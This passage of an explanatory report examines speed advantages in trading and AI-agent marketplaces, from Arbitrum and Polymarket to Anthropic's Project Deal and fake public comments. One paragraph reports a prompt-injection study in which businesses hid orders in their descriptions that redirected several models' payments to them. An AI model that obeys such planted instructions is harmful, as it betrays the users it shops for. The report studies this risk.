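The last column includes profits from trades outside the fast lane. For fast-lane trades alone, Arbitrum's share fell from 12.5% to 6.7%. The researchers don't claim that the firms made an agreement. The firms pay Kairos privately, so outsiders can't tell who kept the difference. As one remedy, the researchers suggest a minimum bid that rises when ether's price is volatile. On earlier data, this would have raised at least 80% of the total of the top bids, assuming the firms had bid the same amounts.

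A person swapping currencies on Arbitrum would hardly notice a 200-millisecond wait. But the depositors who lose money when fast traders exploit their out-of-date prices get none of the auction money directly, and neither study of the auctions measured whether ordinary traders got better prices. Anyone may bid, and a minute of priority typically cost $10–30 before Kairos took over, but only someone with a fast trading program could use it.

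Arbitrum may also start selling faster data about the order of completed transactions. Under a July 2026 proposal, 97% of the subscription revenue would go to the DAO, according to NewsBTC's *Arbitrum Fast Feed Proposal Would Route 97% Of Revenue To DAO Treasury* (2026). Subscribers couldn't reorder transactions, but they could react to them sooner.

### Batching trades on CoW Protocol

CoW Protocol users don't have to compete on speed. Alice signs an order that sets the least ether she will accept and when the order expires. CoW collects such orders privately, and competing firms called solvers bid to fill them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes this as separating the decision about what to trade from the work of carrying it out. Alice delegates that work and doesn't need to stay online after she signs.

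On CoW Swap, as in Taiwan's batch auctions, everyone trading the same pair in one batch gets the same price, so a bot gains nothing by getting its order in ahead of another trader's. CoW's Leupold says in Blockworks' *CoW Swap seeks to solve the MEV problem in decentralized trading* that there is "no concept of first come, first serve".

Since May 2025, CoW Protocol has allowed several solvers to win parts of the same batch. Its *batch auctions* explains how it chooses the winners. Suppose the best separate bids would give Alice 4.75 ether and Ben 2.35, and another solver offers to fill both orders together, giving Alice 4.85 and Ben 2.30. The joint bid has the higher total, but CoW rejects it because Ben would get less than he would from the separate bid. CoW then picks the combination of remaining bids that gives users the most.

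*Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes* (Yuminaga, Chen and Sui, 2025) tested whether solvers deliver better prices. It simulated trades from August 2023 to February 2024 in a pool on Uniswap, a leading pool-based exchange. For trades between ether and digital dollars, CoW was the only one of three solver-based exchanges that consistently beat Uniswap's newer type of pool. The largest trades did at least 0.2% better, or $400 on $200,000, while results for small trades varied widely.

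The simulated trades went to a single pool, and users might have done better by splitting their orders across several. But no bots attacked the simulated trades, so the comparison leaves out any benefit from avoiding sandwich attacks. Direct matches between users, the "coincidence of wants" that gave the protocol its name, are rare, so most of the benefit seems to come from competition among solvers.

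Some of the money that bots would have made goes to users as better prices, and solvers keep the rest as profit. In December 2025, CoW also began charging a fee of about 0.02% and tying solvers' maximum rewards to the fees their trades bring in. Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, found that the top solver's share of trading value then rose from 29.6% to 39.5%. Large orders became more concentrated among a few solvers and small orders less so. Users' average prices didn't detectably change, though the study could have missed a difference of less than about 0.07%, or 70 cents on $1,000.

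### Hiding orders until their place is fixed

Sandwich attacks depend on seeing the victim's order in advance. With threshold encryption, Alice would scramble her order before sending it, and several independent parties would each hold part of the key. They would combine the parts only after fixing the order's place in the queue. A bot would know that a transaction was coming, but not whether it was a purchase or a sale.

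Messias and Ferreira Torres note that such systems tend to add delay and complexity. *Closing the first precondition* proposes going further by combining every trader's secret into a random number that sets the order of trades, then clearing them all at one price. It reports no measured results.

The best evidence so far that hiding orders works comes from networks such as Arbitrum that keep waiting transactions private without encrypting them. Capponi and Zhu cite research that found almost no sandwich attacks on these networks. Users still have to trust the operator, who can read their orders. When hiding orders works, traders keep the money that bots would have taken by exploiting those orders.

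Hiding orders does not protect the depositors in a pool whose price is out of date. An arbitrageur can see that ether has risen on Binance without reading anyone's order, and the first to reach the pool still takes the profit.

### Who makes money on prediction markets

On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people and programs trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of roughly 60%. Both use order books, so waiting offers can go stale, as on a stock exchange.

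Nobody can measure the bots' share of trading exactly. Polymarket's public records identify accounts called wallets, and *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that one person may have several wallets and several people may share one. Dune, a data company, identifies likely bots from trade sizes and patterns of activity. The records do show that financial participation is concentrated. The top 1% of wallets account for 79.2% of it, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

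*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups the people who traded Kalshi's election contracts by how often they traded. It defines return as profit after fees divided by the total value of their trades.

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of trading by value | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
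| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

The study assumes that someone with thousands of trades is either using an algorithm or watching the market constantly. People in the other groups could trade, but on average they lost money, and the most active 0.2% had far more influence on prices. Speed is only one possible reason. People who lose early may stop trading, which leaves the more successful ones in the busiest group. Frequent traders also reuse the same money, which is counted each time in their total and so brings their percentage gains and losses closer to zero.

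Automated traders have a clear advantage in some trades. If "yes" costs 48 cents and "no" costs 49, someone who buys both pays 97 cents and is certain to get a dollar back. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) estimates that traders made $39.6 million on Polymarket from this and similar price mismatches. One account made $2.0 million, and some of the largest accounts traded as often as bots do.

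Other traders exploited the delay between matching a trade and recording it on the blockchain. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) describes an account that bet on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall within five minutes. It placed orders just before the result, then cancelled losing trades before the blockchain recorded them. Of the 287 positions it allowed to go through, 286 won. The people on the other side of the cancelled trades had picked the right outcome but received no payout.

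Language-model agents have done much worse than these specialised programs. *Prediction Arena* (2026) tested a group of models that traded with real money from 9 February to 9 March 2026. They lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves. Being software was clearly not enough to make a profit, though four weeks is a short test and newer models may do better.

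### Fees and delays against fast traders

The most obvious speed race on Polymarket is in contracts on short-term cryptocurrency prices, because bots can watch the same prices on larger exchanges. By March 2026, people and bots were trading $30–40 million of these contracts a day, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

In January 2026, Polymarket began charging a fee to anyone who accepts a waiting offer in its 15-minute cryptocurrency markets. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* reports that the fee goes to traders who post offers. The fee is highest when the odds are near 50–50, where bots had been most active. It was originally $1.56 on 100 shares at 50 cents, according to HODL FM. If news has just made those shares worth 52 cents, the fee cuts a bot's profit from $2 to 44 cents, and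 the bot would lose money on any gap smaller than 1.56 cents a share.

Bots and people who just want to bet pay the same fee. Polymarket has since extended it to other markets, including politics. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) gives the formula for political markets as 0.04 × p × (1 − p) per share at price p. Someone who buys 100 shares at 50 cents pays a $1 fee, or 2% of the stake. People can avoid the fee by posting an offer and waiting, but then they risk trading at an out-of-date price.

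Polymarket also delays orders that would accept an offer immediately. Polymarket's *order lifecycle* sets the delay at 250 milliseconds for some cryptocurrency and financial markets, with separate delays for live sports. At first, bots could exploit the delay by sending an order, watching the price and cancelling if it moved against them. Since 5 June 2026, Polymarket has refused such cancellations, according to *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026).

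This delay gives a program time to withdraw an out-of-date offer, but pressing a button would leave a person only about 20 milliseconds of it. It isn't clear whether the fees or the delays have improved people's results.

Crypto.com's prediction market uses a delay long enough for a person to react. It holds customers' sports bets for three seconds but doesn't delay professional market makers, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Gets a 3-Second Head Start Over Retail in Event Bets* (2025). If a team scores, a market maker can change its prices before customers' bets arrive. A customer who has posted an offer may have time to withdraw it before another customer accepts it, but the delay gives them no extra time against a market maker.

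## Test marketplaces run by language-model agents

Exchanges and ticket sites have rules about whose request comes first. When AI agents shop by exchanging messages, there may be no such rule, and a fast seller gains only if the buyer's agent accepts an offer without waiting for others. Researchers have built test marketplaces to see what agents do. Some are entirely simulated, and in others real people have an agent bargain for them. Nobody in these marketplaces bargains personally against an AI agent, so they provide better evidence about differences in speed or quality between agents than about people who act for themselves.

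### How agents shop in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built by a team mostly from Microsoft. Each customer and each business has its own AI agent. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions and pays. The business's agent answers and sends order proposals listing items and prices.

The businesses are imaginary Mexican restaurants and contractors. One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas for about $11, at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent has to ask about such details because the search results give only names and short descriptions. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

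The researchers score each purchase with a simple formula:

Customer's gain = V × F − P

Here P is the price, and V is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met. V is set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who buys them for $10 gains $12 if the restaurant meets every requirement, but loses $10 if it has no live music.

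The best agents were good at choosing where to buy. When the researchers gave them the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. With an ordinary text search, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest business with the right items but ignored the other requirements.

### Taking the first proposal

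Bansal and colleagues also tested whether it mattered which business replied first. Depending on the model and the type of business, agents chose the first proposal they received 60–100% of the time and almost never chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time.

The researchers describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but the advantage was smaller when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold difference. These percentages would match nine and two purchases out of 15, so the comparison may rest on few transactions.

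A separate test varied the order of three identical businesses in the search results. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, so they didn't simply prefer the first result. They seem to have stopped looking once they had an acceptable offer.

How much this harms the customer is less clear. If the proposals were equally good, an agent that took the first one lost nothing, although it couldn't have known that without waiting. Some indirect evidence suggests that haste does harm. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor proposals early and accepted them. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of better results.

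The bias could leave a business owner who answers messages by hand with little chance of a sale, even with the best offer. The business would still appear in the search results, but the customer would have already paid someone else by the time the owner typed a reply.

The study has no human customers for comparison, and people in a hurry may also hire the first plumber who answers. The agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, as a customer might after a bad meal. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare more offers before choosing. Developers have a good reason to fix this problem because accepting the first offer can leave their users with worse deals, whereas on a stock exchange the firm that acts first usually profits.

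### Collecting offers until a deadline

A marketplace itself could also solve the problem by holding all proposals until a deadline and then giving them to the buyer's agent together. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this rule, but a simple calculation gives an idea of its possible effect.

Suppose two AI agents and a human plumber compete for a job. The agents reply within seconds. The plumber takes 20 minutes on average, and the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the plumber has already taken. The chance that the plumber replies within T minutes is then 1 − e^(−T/20).

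| Time for collecting offers | Plumber replies in time | Plumber gets the job if all offers are equally good | Plumber gets the job if theirs is the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 22% | 7% | 22% |
| 20 minutes | 63% | 21% | 63% |
| 1 hour | 95% | 32% | 95% |

The table assumes that the buyer's agent recognises the best offer and chooses at random between equal ones. Without the deadline, an agent that took the first acceptable offer would almost never hire the plumber. The 13.3% that GPT-4.1 gave to the third contractor probably overstates a person's chances, because that contractor was also a program and may have been only seconds behind.

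The marketplace should also shuffle the proposals, because the order affects some models' choices. In the search test, the small model Qwen3-4B chose the last of three identical businesses 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. The marketplace should keep proposals secret until the deadline, as Feeding America does with its bids, so that a program can't wait for the plumber's price and undercut it by a dollar. Each business should submit only one proposal, or a program could fill the buyer's list with slightly different offers.

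A customer with a burst pipe won't want to wait an hour, so buyers should be able to set their own deadlines. An agent that waits may also lose something scarce. If five agents want the same second-hand bicycle, the seller may accept the first suitable bid, so the buyers have to hurry. Deadlines could also pressure agents to exaggerate what they have for sale. *BazaarBench* (2026) examines agents under deadline pressure in a simulated second-hand market, and checks their claims against records of each item's owner and condition.

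The marketplace would have to enforce the deadline, which current technical standards for AI shopping don't do. These standards help agents communicate and pay, but according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, they lack a layer for allocation, the rule for who gets what.

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studies a related approach. It compares free negotiation, lasting up to 30 rounds, with several rules that collect ranked lists before making any matches. One of these is deferred acceptance. If clients and plumbers used it, each client's agent would submit a ranking of plumbers, and the plumbers would rank the clients. A computer would then take these steps:

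1. It sends each client's application to the plumber the client ranked first.
2. Each plumber provisionally keeps the client they ranked highest, and the computer rejects the others.
3. Rejected clients apply to their next choice. A plumber can drop the client they were keeping if a better one applies.
4. The matches become final when no rejected client has anyone left to try.

The computer starts only after it has all the lists, so submitting one early brings no advantage. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues add in *The Coasean Singularity?* that clients can't gain by misstating their preferences, because they are the side that applies. Few markets use the method because people find it tiring to rank many options, but the economists expect AI agents to make it more practical. The agents in the matching study negotiate in rounds, so the study doesn't measure how much a slow participant would gain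 from the rule.

### A simulated market with slow traders

Chen and colleagues included slow traders when they compared continuous trading with batch clearing in a simulated prediction market. They wrote down their hypotheses and measures before running the simulation, which makes it harder to report only the successes. Thirty imaginary people bet for 12 days on whether up to 60 datasets would be released on time. Ten had strong agents, ten had weak agents, and ten traded slowly without an agent.

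In the first version, the agents were simple programs. Strong agents ignored repeated news stories and combined the rest with their owners' private information. Weak agents treated each repeat as new evidence and sometimes misread the news. The slow traders had only private information and traded in 30% of the steps. Under continuous trading, the agents also went first in every step.

Batch clearing removed only that last disadvantage, by giving everyone who traded in a step the same price. The slow traders' average profit rose sharply, even though they still didn't read the news and still missed three steps in a row about 34% of the time (0.7³).

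In the second version, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 models read the news and estimated the probabilities. The table shows the effect of switching from continuous trading to batch clearing.

| Change after switching to batch clearing | Simple programs, 40 simulated markets | Claude models, 6 simulated markets |
|---|---|---|
| Slow traders' average profit | +12.6 (from −3.4 to +9.2) | −0.83 ± 0.63 |
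| Overall market score | +2.16 (from 2.53 to 4.69) | +1.09 ± 0.27 |

The overall score rewards accurate prices and subtracts points when the market pays out on the wrong result.

Chen and colleagues attribute the slow traders' different results to how strongly the agents reacted to news. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and both the news and a slow trader's private information suggest that the dataset will be released. The simple programs' purchases might push the price to 75 cents before the slow trader can buy. With batch clearing, everyone might pay 65 cents instead. The Claude models gave more moderate forecasts, so their purchases might push the price only to 55 cents. The slow trader would then lose little by buying second, and batch clearing would help little.

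These prices are invented, and the explanation accounts better for the lost benefit than for slow traders doing slightly worse. The researchers treat the six markets with Claude as a pilot and acknowledge that the benefit in the first version depended on their assumption that agents always trade before slow traders.

The result is still a useful warning against adopting batch clearing on the assumption that it protects people. Its value depends on how far prices move before people can respond, which the operator of a real market could measure. That value might also change as models improve, because agents with more confidence in their forecasts would trade more aggressively and could bring back the old gap.

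### Stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal

Slow participants who can't keep up could send agents of their own. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each person had a budget of $100 and spent less than ten minutes in an interview telling Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated without checking back with the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

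Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The employees knew there were several versions but not how they differed. Only one of the all-Opus markets determined who got what.

The marketplace software randomly chose which agent acted next, so an agent gained nothing by answering quickly. This makes the experiment useful for separating an agent's quality from its speed.

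| | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher, though possibly by chance |
| Average fairness rating of its deals | 4.05, compared with 4.06 |

The average price was about $20, so each price difference was 12–13% of a typical sale price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The averages may overstate Opus's advantage in bargaining, since Opus agents might also have been better at spotting good opportunities.

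In one anecdotal case, Opus, a model from late 2025, asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and let several interested buyers bid the price up to $65 instead of settling for the first offer. Haiku sold it for $35.

The fairness ratings used a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The survey showed participants their results from all four markets without revealing which model they had in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Some participants may have noticed the prices but cared more about getting the right item than saving a few dollars.

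Shoppers outside an experiment would have even less information. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026), in *AI agents are deciding who captures the value*, note that people who shop through an agent don't see the products it rejected and can't tell whether a seller paid for a recommendation. They also describe an investigation in which 437 volunteers bought the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one Washington supermarket, the price of a dozen eggs ranged from $3.99 to $4.79, depending on the shopper. Consumer groups could similarly test shopping agents by asking several to buy the same items and publishing what each one paid.

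People with weak agents may find it hard to compensate with better instructions. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for these sellers' higher initial asking prices. Equal budgets didn't remove the gap between weak and strong agents either. Tomašev and colleagues consider auctions as a way to share resources fairly among agents, and an auction with sealed bids or a single price would at least leave less to haggle over.

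Weak agents can also be easier to cheat. Bansal and colleagues let dishonest businesses hide instructions in their descriptions, such as an order to choose that business regardless of other factors. These instructions often redirected all payments by GPT-4o and two smaller models to those businesses, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A market's rules can change how much a better agent is worth. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, people represented by Sonnet made 12.5 units more profit per 12-day market than people represented by Haiku when the market paid its news monitor only for new evidence. When it paid for every report, including repeats, the gap was 2.9 units, which was smaller than its margin of error. The researchers didn't establish why the gap shrank. Paying for every report also led to more contracts being settled wrongly, so it would be a poor way to make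 agents more equal.

### What agents don't know about their owners

One participant's agent in Project Deal bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The purchase matched his taste but not his needs, and an agent that negotiated faster or harder would have made the same mistake.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this problem more carefully. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could compare the agent's choices with the person's own ranking.

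Ten books make 45 pairs. The agents agreed with their owners about which book was better in 61% of them, or about 27. Guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls the agents' result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but they still got about four in ten comparisons wrong.

According to Chen and colleagues, the 201 participants ended up with books that scored an average of 0.55 on their own rankings, when 0.89 was possible. The agents' imprecise knowledge of people's preferences accounted for 85% of the shortfall. If the causes are additive, agents that understood their owners perfectly would have raised the average to about 0.84, while perfect trading with the same limited knowledge would have raised it only to about 0.60.

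The researchers also reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's success in negotiation more than the instructions did. Bargaining skill therefore mattered in both projects, but most people in the book market would have gained more from an agent that knew them better.

Delegating to an agent is likely to work best when people want something simple. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house with buying one. A seller mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things. Small errors in describing each preference can add up to a bad choice. An agent could probably sell shares more reliably than it could choose a birthday present.

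An agent can avoid some mistakes by asking its owner before it commits. Bansal and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in high-stakes purchases, and Anthropic says the lack of human approval in its market was not a model for real use. But asking brings back the delay that delegation was supposed to remove. If the owner is in a meeting for two hours, an agent that waits for approval may lose the item to one that doesn't. A deadline for collecting offers would help here too, because the agent could present the three best offers after the deadline and the owner would have time to choose.

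### Who gains when everyone has an agent

The economists' case for agents is that they make markets easier to use. Finding a seller, comparing prices, negotiating and checking a contract all take time, and people often settle for a worse deal to avoid the work. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do much of this at very low cost. An agent could contact dozens of landlords at once, or start negotiating for a summer rental 18 months in advance.

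These savings could matter most to people with the least time or experience. A family might buy a house once in ten years from a professional who sells one every week. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could draw on millions of transactions to bargain more like a professional. Agents could also keep people from choosing phone contracts that don't suit how much they call, a mistake some companies profit from.

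A person with a mediocre agent might therefore be better off than they were without one, and still get worse terms than someone with an excellent agent. Project Deal gives some support to the first point, since participants were generally satisfied and 46% said they would pay for a similar service. But the experiment had no group of employees trading for themselves, so we can't tell whether the agents got better deals than their owners would have.

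The gap between agents may depend on what better performance costs. Shahidi and colleagues point out that software is cheap to copy, which should keep prices low. But if an agent bargains better with more computing power, people with more money or more at stake can buy an advantage. The economists expect the benefit of extra computing to shrink at some point. If that happens early, a cheap agent would be nearly as good as an expensive one for everyday purchases.

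Free agents may have other drawbacks. A company could fund one with advertising, or a shopping site could provide one that favours its own products. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, call the second kind a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that bowling alleys supply to customers. It may work more smoothly on that site than an agent the customer brings, but it is less likely to mention that another shop is cheaper. The right to bring one's own agent, which was at issue in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, therefore affects the terms customers get as well as whether their agents can enter the site.

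Giving everyone an agent would remove most of the delay caused by sleep and work, since even a cheap agent can answer messages at night. But if buyers' agents kept accepting the first proposal, businesses would still have a reason to pay for faster replies, and Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race in response times. People who continued to answer for themselves would be at a greater disadvantage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper.

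Making it easier to participate can also make a market worse for everyone in it. In an example from Shahidi and colleagues, each job applicant gains by having an agent send more applications, but employers then have more to sort through and may find it harder to pick the right person. Someone who spends an evening on one careful application competes for attention with people whose agents sent a hundred. The economists expect platforms to respond with charges or limits, such as a fee for each post on social media. A fee for each job application would discourage mass applications, but people who are out of work would be least able to afford it.

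## Public consultations: comments produced faster than officials can read

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally. Federal agencies usually have to ask for comments before they change a rule. People have weeks or months to reply, so answering first brings no advantage. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. Reading them at one minute each would have taken one official about 180 years of full-time work.

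### Who wrote the 2017 comments

The New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the net neutrality comments sent to the FCC were fake, according to Arbel's (2021) report for the Associated Press. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 7.7 million of them to one college student in California.

| Source | Comments | Position on repeal | Names used |
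|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | 8.5 million | For | Real people, without their consent |
| A 19-year-old student | 7.7 million | Against | Invented |
| Other fake comments | about 1.6 million | Against | Invented |
| Comments not found to be fake | about 4 million | Both | – |

The industry campaign cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents a comment. According to Law&Crime, marketing companies offered people rewards such as discounted children's films in exchange for personal details, and invited them to join the campaign at the same time. The companies then fabricated responses. One comment carried the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier. Three of the companies later agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

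The FCC voted for repeal in December 2017. Its chairman, Ajit Pai, told senators in letters published by the FCC (2018) that the agency didn't count comments for and against a proposal or check who had sent them. He said the fakes had not affected the decision because the agency "did not rely on or cite" comments that gave an opinion without an explanation. The industry group had expected numbers to matter and hoped to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover". If Pai was right, real people who wrote only that they opposed repeal had no more influence than the fakes.

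This happened years before ChatGPT. Schneier (2021) noted that investigators caught the scheme because it was fairly crude, and warned that AI could produce genuine-seeming comments on the same scale.

### Southern California's gas heater rules

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. The district had estimated the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments.

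CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered campaign platform, generated the emails, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The consultant who hired CiviClick is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the gas utility's parent company.

The headline goes further than the evidence. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign, though the company sells AI tools for personalising messages. CiviClick also says it contacted more than half a million people. If so, a 4% response rate would account for all the emails.

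Some of the emails were suspicious. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. Another thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders and got five replies. Two people confirmed their emails and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample of the senders, the share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

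The effect on the vote is just as uncertain. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The consultant said they made "a massive difference in turning the tide", but he said it in a sponsored article, where he had an incentive to boast. The board was also under pressure from a federal prosecutor who had threatened to sue, and almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so even a small effect could have been decisive, but no one has measured it.

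Regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area received emails from a similar campaign, run through a platform called Speak4. Ten people named as senders said they had not sent them. The Sierra Club, which supported the Southern California rules, reports in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) that 22 elected officials have asked for an investigation of both campaigns. In both cases, the evidence that some people didn't send the emails that carried their names is stronger than the evidence that AI wrote them.

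### Bots and chatbots in Britain

A 2023 British consultation on smoking and youth vaping received 118,756 responses. The health department identified 90,835 of them as coming from bots, and officials were able to remove most of the false responses. University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) announced the findings of Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore's study of the incident.

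Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that all but two of the flagged responses answered the same three questions, and that over 99.9% of them opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a newspaper report that 79.6% of the remaining responses supported the plans. If everyone had answered the question about the plans and the department had counted the bots, support would have appeared to be about 19%. The department excluded them, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

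The flagged responses contained only ticked boxes, which a simple script could have produced, although news reports called them "AI bots". The researchers couldn't check the department's classification independently. Still, it seems unlikely that 90,000 real people would have answered so uniformly without one adding a written remark.

Public bodies also receive letters from real people who use chatbots. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the British newspaper's reporting, quotes a Labour Party correspondence manager who says that AI now plays some part in half the emails she receives. A chatbot writes a letter in seconds, but staff still need to read and answer it. Researchers call this problem "agentic flooding". Most of these letters concern individual cases rather than consultations. Planning Magazine describes an example closer to a consultation, a British service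 that automatically sends a person's objection to every housing project under review.

Suppose a council has time to read 2,000 comments on a new road and 1,500 residents write in. Officials can read every comment, and do. If a campaign adds 18,500 more and officials read 2,000 at random, they will see about 150 from residents. Residents can still comment on the same terms as before, but each now has only a 10% chance of having their comment read.

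### Checking who sent a comment

The FCC could have emailed every commenter a link and ignored each comment until someone clicked its link. This would have stopped many of the comments in real people's names, provided the email addresses belonged to those people. It would have been less effective against the student, since a program can create email addresses as well as names. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Management of Public Comments in a Digital Age* (2021) discusses another option, reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from programs. It might have slowed the student, but ticket brokers have found ways around such tests.

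Requiring an identity document or a personhood credential, as described for ticket lotteries, would have done more to stop both the student and the marketing companies. But the industry, like a ticket broker, could still have paid real people to submit comments, perhaps for the 50 cents a comment it was already spending.

Checks also discourage genuine commenters. In California, only 3% of the people staff contacted replied. They had less reason to answer than someone who has just written a comment, but any extra step would cause some people to drop out. A factory worker who wants to report a pollution problem may also be afraid to give a name. Pai defended the lack of checks partly by arguing that they would burden commenters and cost the FCC a great deal.

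### Filtering out AI-written text

A filter for AI-written text would not have caught the fake comments of 2017, because language models didn't write them. It might catch more today, but it would also remove comments from people who used AI to express their own views, perhaps because they write in a second language, have dyslexia, or don't know how to address a regulator.

Suppose 1,000 residents comment, 400 of them with help from AI, and a campaign adds 9,000 AI-written comments. A detector catches 90% of AI-written text and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

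| | Before filtering | After filtering | After filtering with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign's comments | 9,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Residents who used AI | 400 | 40 | 0 |
| Residents who didn't | 600 | 570 | 600 |

The filter raises the residents' share of comments from 10% to about 40%, but it removes comments from 390 residents. The council wants to know whether a resident holds the view, but the detector identifies only how the resident produced the text. A more accurate detector would therefore exclude even more of the residents who used AI.

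Real detectors make less predictable errors. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that paraphrasing and translation can defeat them, and that they can wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. A campaign can test its comments against a detector and rewrite any that it flags, but a resident who writes one comment is unlikely to do this.

Signs of coordination, such as thousands of messages from one address, are a better reason to set comments aside. Officials could then notify the senders and restore any comment whose author confirms it.

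### Grouping comments and weighing reasons

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends treating identical comments as one comment with many signatures, according to Next TV's *FCC Gets Federal Direction on Handling Bogus, Mass Comments*. The Pew Research Center found that only 6% of the 2017 comments were unique, so this would have left about 1.3 million to read. At a minute each, that would take one person 11 years of full-time work.

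Matching identical text won't catch a campaign that uses a language model to word every comment differently. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to group comments by the issues they raise. Officials would count repeated comments as a sign of public concern but not as additional evidence. If one engineer submits measurements of slow internet traffic and 10,000 people send the same complaint, officials would consider the measurements separately. The count of complaints could still be badly wrong, as in 2017, when about four-fifths of it would have been fake.

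Official comment counts can also be unreliable. A 2026 proposal on federal research grants officially attracted 496,769 comments (McKenzie, 2026). *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* argues that the true number was probably close to the 50,000 already published, because anyone can easily inflate the website's counter. Although the total is disputed, Tech Policy Press analyzed about 51,000 comments and found that 94% opposed the proposal and only about 16% were form letters.

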